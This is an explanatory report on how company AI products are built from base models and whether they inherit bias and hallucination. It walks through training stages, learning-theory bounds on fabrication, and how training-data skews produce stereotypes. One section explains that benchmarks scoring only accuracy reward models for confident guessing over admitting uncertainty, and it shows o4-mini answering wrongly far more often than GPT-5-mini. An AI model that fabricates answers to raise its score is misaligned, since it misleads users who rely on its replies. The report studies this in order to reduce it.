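# Bias and hallucination in base models and the products fine-tuned from them

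## How a company's AI product is built from a base model

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Such models now run customer-service assistants, search tools for office documents and software that sorts job applications. They have two well-known faults. They sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination, and they sometimes treat people or choices in skewed ways, which is broadly called bias. Few companies train a language model from scratch. Most adapt one that a developer such as OpenAI or Alibaba has already trained to their own business, which raises the concern that their products will inherit its faults.

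Whether a product shares its base model's biases and hallucinations depends on how it is built from that model. As a hypothetical example, a company that installs and repairs boilers wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about fault codes, water pressure, warranties and payment plans.

### Pretraining

A developer trains the base model before a company builds a product from it. The developer gathers text from websites, books, code and scientific papers, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave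 to that token. If a manual reads "the gauge should show about 1.5 bar" and "1.5" is one token, the penalty is 0.51 for a model that gave "1.5" a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 for a model that gave it 0.01. Training changes the second model's weights more.

That penalty doesn't measure truth or fairness. A token from a manufacturer's manual counts as much as one from a confused forum post, unless the developer has filtered out or repeated either source. The result is a base model, meaning a model that has had only pretraining. It has learned a lot about boilers, but it would make a poor help assistant. Given a customer's question about low pressure, it might continue with a second customer's complaint, because pages with such questions often continue that way.

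*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter phase called midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining text to prepare the models for later training. Even a base model may therefore have been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like writing, which makes it less distinct from an assistant than the terms suggest.

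### The developer's post-training

The developer next turns the base model into an assistant model, which answers users' questions. This post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In SFT, the dataset contains thousands of prompts, each paired with a helpful, well-formatted response. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on working out which texts a model has trained on, describes SFT as using the same next-token loss as pretraining. The model therefore learns in the same way as before, and only the text it learns to imitate changes.

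The company next trains the model by reward. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. When a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code, a fixed rule can supply the score instead. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the scoring model and trains the language model on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

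One detail of the human-feedback method bears on inheritance. The quantity it maximises is roughly

reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets how strongly the penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point. Developers include the penalty because a model that chases reward without restraint can drift into odd text that happens to score well. But it also means that the procedure, by design, preserves much of what was there before. Whether that includes the flaws is an empirical matter.

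All of this training adjusts the weights set in pretraining and does not add a separate store of facts. It also takes much less time than pretraining. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining and its follow-up phases took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. But time is a crude measure of influence, because a short phase of training can change behaviour a lot.

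Outsiders can rarely look at a model between these phases. Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, is an exception. Its first generation was trained on 15 trillion tokens. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a second generation that continues the pretraining and then goes through SFT, training by reward and preference training. They have released the base model and later checkpoints separately, so a researcher who finds a flaw in the final assistant can check at which stage it appeared.

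### What the company adds

The heating company starts from the assistant model, which is unlikely to contain the company's tariffs, its warranty terms or the fault codes of last year's boiler. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) names two widely used ways to supply this information.

One method is retrieval. The company stores its manuals and policies in a searchable index. When a customer asks about a fault code, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. The model's weights don't change. Guruprakash and Krithika call retrieval the default for company systems that must answer from documents the developer never trained the model on, but they note that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it faithfully.

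The other way is to fine-tune the model on the company's own material, so that it can answer closed-book, from what its weights store. Changing every weight is expensive, and many companies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. Removing *BA* restores the original model exactly.

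*Wnuan* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing District Heating Group fine-tuned a model. The team first turned internal documents into question-and-answer pairs. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on 221,294 of these, mixed with 106,950 general examples meant to preserve its other abilities. Then they collected 56,147 questions that the fine-tuned model still got wrong and used rewards to train it on those. A judge model scored each answer, with 60 per cent of the reward for correctness, 30 per cent for quality of reasoning and style, and 10 per cent for format.

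Before fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues had the target model rewrite the answers in the company's training examples in its own words, and they kept a rewrite only if its meaning stayed close to the original. About three quarters of the company's examples were replaced by rewrites. The filter probably prevented most factual changes, but the model was still learning partly from its own phrasing, which makes it harder to tell which behavior comes from the old model and which from the adaptation.

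A company's choice of route depends partly on what developers allow. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before. According to the notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, existing customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. A heating company starting today would more likely fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, or use retrieval. A few firms train their models more extensively. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters takes an open-weight model, continues its pretraining on the firm's own data and then runs several stages of post-training.

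The finished product contains more than the model. A heating company, for example, will write standing instructions ("answer only questions about our products"), add filters for abusive or risky output, and pass some conversations to a human. Customers interact with this whole system. The additions may keep a flaw in the model from reaching them, but may also cause faults that have nothing to do with the model.

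### The trouble with the word "base"

Many researchers and companies use "base model" to mean whatever model they started from, even if a developer has already post-trained it. For example, Shi and colleagues call Alibaba's Qwen3-32B "Wnuan-Base". Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 has no released base model at that size, so Wnuan-Base must be an assistant model. OpenAI also uses "base models" to mean the released models that customers fine-tune.

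When "base" is used in the loose sense, a comparison of base and fine-tuned models measures how the company's training changed an assistant. It cannot show what pretraining contributed, because the developer had already post-trained the model. Someone who treats the result as evidence about base models in the strict sense will attribute flaws or strengths to pretraining that may have come from later training.

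### Hallucination and bias

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date looked just like a correct answer, which makes this kind of error hard for users to catch.

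Researchers often separate falsehoods that conflict with the outside world, such as the birthdays, from statements that contradict the prompt. The heating assistant could produce either. It could invent a meaning for a fault code that no manual lists, or it could misreport the pressure even with the right page in its prompt. Retrieval helps with the invented code if the search works, but it is less clear that it helps with the misreading.

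Bias covers two rather different things. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. It would be social bias if the heating assistant offered a payment plan less readily to customers with foreign-sounding names than to other customers in the same circumstances. A test can measure the difference in treatment much more easily than the history behind it.

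A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from consistent judgment, and it need not involve any social group. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, use the framing effect as an example. A model may prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. Cognitive and social bias overlap somewhat, since the cognitive bias tests that Itzhak and colleagues use include one for stereotyping. But evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to the other, because a model could learn to treat names evenly and still be swayed by wording.

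### The claim that products inherit the flaws

In a Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. They gave an early warning that its defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". Part of their reasoning was that almost all the leading language systems of the time descended from a handful of models, so one flaw could reach many products. They also expected adaptation to change the shared model only slightly, in which case its internal properties should largely determine the harm that users experience.

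That sentence comes from the abstract, and the body of the report is inconsistent on the point. One passage is just as absolute, saying that any flaws are "blindly inherited by all adapted models", but another says only that AI systems "might inherit" the same biases. The fairness chapter distinguishes intrinsic bias, a property of the shared model, from extrinsic harm, which people suffer in a particular use, and lists biases introduced during adaptation among the causes of that harm. The report even allows that a model capable of toxic output could be tolerable with the right precautions downstream. A single counterexample would disprove the literal claim about all adapted models, so it is more useful to ask how often flaws carry over and how strongly.

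Later work shares this concern and tries to define and test it. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) defines the harm as a function of the data and methods used in pretraining and adaptation. This definition is sensible but leaves open how much each contributes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) treats it as an empirical question whether systems built on a shared model end up failing the same people. For social bias, the idea of inherited harm is called the bias transfer hypothesis, which Steed, Panda and colleagues tested in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022).

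In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues had in mind base models such as BERT and GPT-3. The heating company starts from an assistant instead, so a flaw in the base model reaches the product only if it persists through two steps, first when the developer turns the base model into an assistant and then when the company turns the assistant into a product. From the company's point of view, a habit introduced by the developer's post-training is also inherited, even though it did not come from pretraining.

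"Inheritance" can then mean at least three things, and they call for different tests.

The simplest claim is that the flaw persists after adaptation. If the assistant model invents fault codes, the heating company's version will keep inventing them at about the same rate. Researchers test this by asking the model the same questions before and after adaptation. A large drop in that rate would count against the claim.

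A subtler possibility is that adapting the model hides the flaw without removing it. The adapted model does well on ordinary tests, but the old tendency remains in its weights and returns when a customer words a question unusually or someone trains the model further. Itzhak and colleagues similarly distinguish latent bias, the patterns a model acquired in pretraining, from observed bias, which appears in its output. Good test scores cannot refute the claim that a flaw is hidden, so the claim deserves belief only if someone can predict what would bring the flaw out or can find it inside the model.

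Adaptation can also create the flaw. For example, if the company's old service records show that staff made some neighbourhoods wait longer for appointments, the model may learn that pattern. A customer who sees only the finished product cannot tell whether the flaw arose this way or was inherited from the base model. Experimenters can, by fine-tuning the same base model on different data and checking whether the flaw changes with the data. The answer affects who should fix the problem, since a better base model from the developer will do little about a bias that comes from the company's own records.

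All three can be true of the same product, for different flaws. There are several kinds of evidence about them. Mathematical proofs show which errors a model must make under stated assumptions, and studies of training text examine what the model could have learned from it. Controlled experiments change one stage and keep the others fixed, while researchers who inspect a model's internals look for tendencies that don't show in its answers. Trials on company documents are closer to the heating company's situation, and audits and court cases are the closest to the customer's. However, audits and court cases seldom reveal which stage caused the flaw.

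## What learning theory proves about fabrication

A base model would make some things up even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this, under stated assumptions, in the paper that contains the three wrong birthdays. They use learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from a limited number of examples. They show that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones.

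### From writing to recognising

Leaving gibberish aside, each plausible string of text that a model might produce is either valid or an error. *V* is the set of valid strings, *E* is the set of errors, and |*V*| and |*E*| are their sizes. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution *p*, which gives errors no probability. Real training text does contain errors, but these should only raise the model's error rate, so a lower bound on the error rate that holds for clean text is conservative. The base model has its own distribution, *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to strings in *E*.

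The recognition task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, works like this. Someone tosses a coin. On heads they draw a string from the training distribution, and on tails they pick one from *E*, with every error equally likely. A classifier sees the string and must judge whether it is valid. Any language model can do this job, because it gives a probability to every string. The rule is to accept a string if *p̂* gives it a probability above 1/|*E*| and to reject it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of strings that this classifier gets wrong, then

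err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates strings that the classifier accepts and how often such strings occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the coin, which lands on tails half the time. On tails, each false string has a 1/|*E*| chance of being drawn, so a false string that the classifier wrongly accepts adds 1/(2|*E*|) to err_iiv. The classifier accepts that string because the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the string adds at least twice as much to err.

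The classifier can also wrongly reject true strings. Suppose the rejected true strings make up 30% of the training distribution, which adds 15 percentage points to err_iiv. The model must then put 30% of its own probability, give or take δ, on rejected strings. Very little of that can go to true strings, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must go to false strings.

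The bound can be very tight, as an example with one birthday shows. Suppose the training distribution always gives the person's correct date, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and δ is zero. It classifies every wrong date correctly and the one valid date incorrectly, so err_iiv is one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

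A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The classifier still rejects the correct date, so err_iiv is still one half, but the model puts all its probability on a string that never occurs in this training distribution. That makes δ equal to 1, and the bound drops below zero. A model can therefore avoid this minimum error rate only by departing from the distribution it is pretrained to match.

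### Why pretraining keeps δ small

δ measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. δ is a much weaker check, because it compares the model with the training distribution at only one threshold. A model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible string passes it perfectly.

The pretraining loss is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over strings *x* from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues imagine taking a trained model, multiplying the probability of every accepted string by a factor *s*, and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the set of accepted strings, the loss changes by

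−*p*(*A*) log *s* + log(1 − *p̂*(*A*) + *s*·*p̂*(*A*)).

At *s* = 1, the slope of this expression is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), whose absolute value is δ. If accepted strings make up 70% of the model's output but only 60% of the training distribution, the slope is 0.1, so making *s* slightly smaller would lower the loss. When no small change to *s* lowers the loss, δ is zero.

This argument assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. It also concerns the loss on the whole distribution the training text came from, not only on the sample the developer collected. A model that only recited its sample would never err, but it would fail at the goal of pretraining because it would give no probability to the rest of the distribution.

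Kalai and colleagues reprint two plots from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as evidence from a real system, both covering multiple-choice questions with options A to D. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were right, and afterwards they matched less well. The plots only illustrate the argument, because GPT-4 is now several generations old and calibration over four options differs from δ.

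The second plot is relevant to inheritance because it suggests that post-training can move a model away from the condition that forces errors. But a large δ permits a low error rate without guaranteeing one, since a model could also become miscalibrated by growing more confident in wrong dates.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is of little use without a value for err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues work one out for what they call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that would let a model deduce one from another. In their setting, every question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers, independently of all other questions. Some training examples pair a question with an answer, and others pair it with "I don't know".

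If no training example answers a question, the trained model contains no information about the answer, just as if the correct answer were drawn after training. The classifier therefore does no better than a coin toss on such questions. So err_iiv is at least about half the probability that an answer drawn from the training distribution concerns such a question, and twice err_iiv is at least about that full probability.

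Nobody can observe that probability directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it from the share of a sample that appears exactly once. Suppose the heating company's engineers log 1,000 faults, and 50 of the codes turn up only once. The chance that the next fault shows a code not yet in the log is then about 5%. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Their Theorem 2 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

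err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c* and "min" takes the smallest such number over all questions.

For birthdays, |*E_c*| is 364, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. If the singleton rate is 20% and there are 100 million training examples, the third term is about 1.5 points, so the floor is about 18% minus δ. With a million examples, the third term grows to about 12 points and the floor falls to under 8%. With 10,000 examples, the third term exceeds 90 points and the bound is uninformative. The paper's rule of thumb, that a singleton rate of 20% means errors on at least 20% of birthdays, is therefore a simplification for very large training sets.

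The proof holds even if the model memorises every fact it saw once. Those facts matter because they indicate how much the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises the answers it has seen and, in the case with 100 million examples, errs at most about 20.1% of the time. So no proof could establish a much higher minimum error rate for calibrated models.

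The theorem is harder to apply to a company's own fine-tuning. The Beijing district heating project used 221,294 company examples. At that size the third term is about 23 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% would again give no floor. Such a model might still fabricate a lot, but this theorem couldn't prove it.

Kalai and Vempala published an earlier form of the result, without prompts or abstention (declining to answer), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested it on facts whose frequencies they controlled. They started with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the share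 of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Although 50% is only half the singleton rate, it does not violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small, older language models on invented biographies. The models again made fewer false statements when the biographies contained fewer one-off facts. They also tried to lower the floor by making the models overconfident. Late in training one model, T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. False statements fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

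However, the same late repetition made two GPT-2 models worse. Repetition early in training helped them, but only by 8 to 10%. GPT-2's design is closer to that of current assistants, so I'm wary of the 40% figure.

Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, also reviewed the paper for the journal that published it. An independent repeat on larger models would be stronger evidence.

The singleton account doesn't explain some well-known fabrications, such as invented references to books and articles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss these in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work. Few titles should appear only once in training data, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and other people cite them. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This doesn't contradict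 the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but something else must produce those errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### Errors with other causes

The general bound covers any reason a model might fail at Is-It-Valid, including a design that cannot represent the right answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. If one sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and another begins "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both. It has no way to distinguish the sentence that should continue "her mind" from the one that should continue "his mind", however much text it is trained on, so if the two are equally common it must be wrong at least half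 the time.

Letter counting is a more recent case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so most of the letters don't reach it individually. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, they infer that V3's errors came from the model and not from missing data.

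Other questions have a definite answer that no feasible computation can find. If a user asks for the decryption of a securely encrypted message, a model can't compute which text is right, so it will either err or abstain.

Unfamiliar prompts can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and that some models may get wrong. They offer no separate theorem for such prompts, or for errors copied from the training text.

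What a company can do about an error depends on its cause. Retrieval can fill a gap in the model's knowledge, but it probably won't stop the heating assistant from miscounting the characters in a serial number. To prevent that error, the company may need a different model or a separate counting program.

### Why post-training may leave the problem in place

An assistant model could get below the floor by learning to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial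 credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show how far such scores can mislead. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

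o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with a probability *q* of being right expects *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* from answering. This is above zero when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

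*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The first version of the paper gives 2 for 75%, which would set the threshold at about 67%; the *Nature* version has the correct figure. The heating company could use the same arithmetic in its own tests. If a wrong fault code does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

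Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating penalties would change which methods look worthwhile by adding a simple check to four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary grading, the check lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the check raised every model's score (Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55). With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

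The proof about guessing is sound, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker who cares only about the score. The claim that benchmark scores are the main reason assistants still fabricate is about how developers behave, and the experiment doesn't test it. The experimenters also didn't train a model under the new scoring. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy. This is some evidence that developers can resist the pressure to maximize benchmark scores.

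### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to any broader claim, they describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never errs. OpenAI's summary of the paper lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, because models can abstain. Vempala went further in a talk on the research, saying that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

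Even for base models, "inevitable" needs some qualification. The theorem shows that a model will make errors if it is well calibrated and faces facts it cannot infer. It gives no meaningful minimum error rate for national capitals, which appear many times in the training text, and base models rarely get those wrong.

The lookup program is also nearly useless as an assistant, and another line of theory addresses that limitation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) asked whether a program that sees only valid examples from an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, recount that it can, even though it may never be able to identify the language. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work, together with a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond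 its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The lookup program is consistent with this result because it avoids errors by giving up nearly all its range.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows errors to continue forever at a limited rate, whereas earlier work in this line required them to stop eventually. It proves a strict hierarchy, in which the allowed rate determines which collections of languages a program can generate. These results concern formal languages and a program that sees an endless stream of examples, so they don't give an error rate for an actual product.

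Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim in their title, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They argue from computability theory, which studies what computer programs can calculate given unlimited time. Whether this result conflicts with the lookup program depends on the definition of hallucination. If every failure to return the correct answer counts, then "I don't know" is a hallucination, and no program that faces unanswerable questions can avoid hallucinating. If only false statements count, a program can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The difference would probably matter to a customer with a broken boiler, since "I don't know" sends them to an engineer and an invented fault code may not.

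Das and Srivastava define *innovation* as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. To see why, suppose one in a thousand unseen statements is true, and the model cannot distinguish it from the rest. If the model assigns 10% of its probability to unseen statements, on average about 9.99 percentage points will go to false ones. More training data will not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. The lookup program avoids this problem too, because it never produces a statement outside its training data.

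How far the proof applies to assistants depends largely on its assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but much less so for sums, conclusions that follow from known facts, or a new wording of a sentence in a boiler manual. Das and Srivastava also count a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training text, and they leave out prompts, so their model doesn't cover a manual page that the software retrieves. Their result is a strong reason to doubt an assistant that answers from memory about facts it has never seen, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that rewords a retrieved page.

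## What the training text contributes to bias and false answers

Suppose that 80% of the sentences about heating engineers in a model's training text use "he" and 20% use "she". A well-trained base model that has to choose between the two words will give "he" a probability of about 0.8. The output depends on how the software picks a word. If it samples according to the probabilities, "he" appears about 80% of the time, which reproduces the skew. If it always takes the most likely word, "he" appears every time, which amplifies the skew even though the model's probabilities match the text.

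Many settings fall between these extremes. Temperature, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.7, "he" gets 0.8^(1/0.7) = 0.727 and "she" gets 0.2^(1/0.7) = 0.100, so the share of "he" rises to 88%. If a developer trained a new model on that output and sampled from it in the same way, the share would reach 94%, and one more round would take it to 98%.

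In real models, repeated training on synthetic text can amplify bias, but it doesn't always, and the increase can be uneven. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures the gap between the likelihoods a model assigns to men's and women's biographies over repeated rounds of this training. For dietitians, the gap against men's biographies grew from 0.12 in the pretrained model to 0.50 after an initial round and 0.57 after five more, so most of the increase came early. For DJs, the gap shrank.

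### How skews get into the text

One source of bias is who wrote the training text. Dolma, the Allen Institute for AI's open corpus of about three trillion tokens, is less than 2% non-English and draws heavily on text from Western countries. A model trained on it mostly learns how English speakers who publish on the web describe the world.

Bias also comes from what people choose to write about. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that women are the subjects of fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies. The collection would be skewed even if every biography were accurate. People also tend to mention what surprises them. A writer is more likely to specify "a female plumber" than "a male plumber", and boiler owners post about breakdowns far more than about boilers that work. How often something appears in text is therefore a poor guide to how common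 it is.

Developers then remove some of what people wrote. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examines C4, a filtered collection of web pages. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word on a blocklist, which was first written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", so it can remove health pages as well as pornography. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

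A typical quality filter is a classifier that keeps web pages resembling a reference set, such as Wikipedia and books. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran the filter used for GPT-3 on American high school newspapers. It favoured newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. They argue that any such filter encodes a view about whose language is good.

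It is harder to show that filtering changes a model's stereotypes in a predictable direction. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models that differed only in their training text. It used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests that pair a stereotyped sentence with a counter-stereotyped one, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher length-adjusted probability. A score of 50 means the model has no overall preference for either version.

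Keeping only the tenth of documents that one quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought gender scores closer to 50 on both tests, but race scores rose on one test and fell on the other.

These effects may be partly chance. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten smaller models trained on the same text with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 points, slightly more than the largest filtering effect above. Scores for physical appearance, which are based on only 72 pairs, spanned 19.44 points. A developer who trains one model on each version of a corpus can't easily tell whether a better score comes from the filter or the seed.

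### Matching word counts to what models write

Open corpora let researchers compare word counts in the training text with the model's output. Thaler and colleagues did this for 220 occupations, using the Dolma corpus and OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 of the 220 leaned female, with "homemaker" the highest at 84.8%.

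They then had the base model and two post-trained versions complete or answer 23 prompts per job, which gave over three million responses. In the base model's output, women's share was on average 8.52 percentage points lower than in the corpus. It fell by 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry but rose by 2.69 points in cleaning jobs. So the base model mostly kept the corpus's pattern and exaggerated the shortage of women.

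Some of that exaggeration may come from the counting method. Thaler and colleagues counted the corpus sentence by sentence but classified whole responses, and discarded any response that mentioned both genders. Suppose each response mentions two unrelated people, and the model makes each one "he" 80% of the time, matching the corpus. Then 64% of responses are all male, 4% are all female and 32% are mixed. Discarding the mixed responses leaves a set that is 94% male. Most responses probably follow a single person, which would make the distortion smaller, but the 8.52 points are still not a clean measure of amplification.

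The sampling method mattered less than the opening example might suggest. Together with prompt type, it explained under 3% of the variation in women's share. However, none of the four methods always chose the most likely word, and the lowest temperature was 0.7. Differences between jobs are also so large that a shift from 80% to 88% would account for little of the total variation.

The direction reversed after post-training, with women's share 10.53 points above the corpus after supervised fine-tuning and 27.12 points above it in the final assistant. The prompts for the post-trained models were also worded differently, so training may not explain the whole change. The stereotyped ordering of jobs partly survived. In the final assistant, women's share rose by 51.78 points in the sciences but only 7.13 in installation and repair, which includes mechanics.

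Yahia and colleagues matched counts to behaviour at a finer scale, pair by pair. They measured how strongly two words go together by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ *P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*)·*P*(*v*)) ].

If "lazy" appears within 40 words of "Italy" four times as often as chance would predict, and "diligent" appears exactly as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) scores with "Italy" are 2 and 0. The difference of 2 measures how much more strongly the corpus associates "Italy" with the stereotype than with its opposite. The question is whether models prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when this difference is larger, after controlling for sentence length and word frequency.

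Untrained models showed no such relationship. The relationship was clear from step 2,000 of training onwards in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older open model trained on a different corpus. In OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training. The bias score rose over the same period. The OLMo 2 model with a billion weights had a CrowS-Pairs score of 46 before training, 56 after 10,000 steps and 58 after 20,000. The model picks up stereotypes while it is learning to predict ordinary language, as one would expect if the stereotypes and the predictive ability come from the same word patterns.

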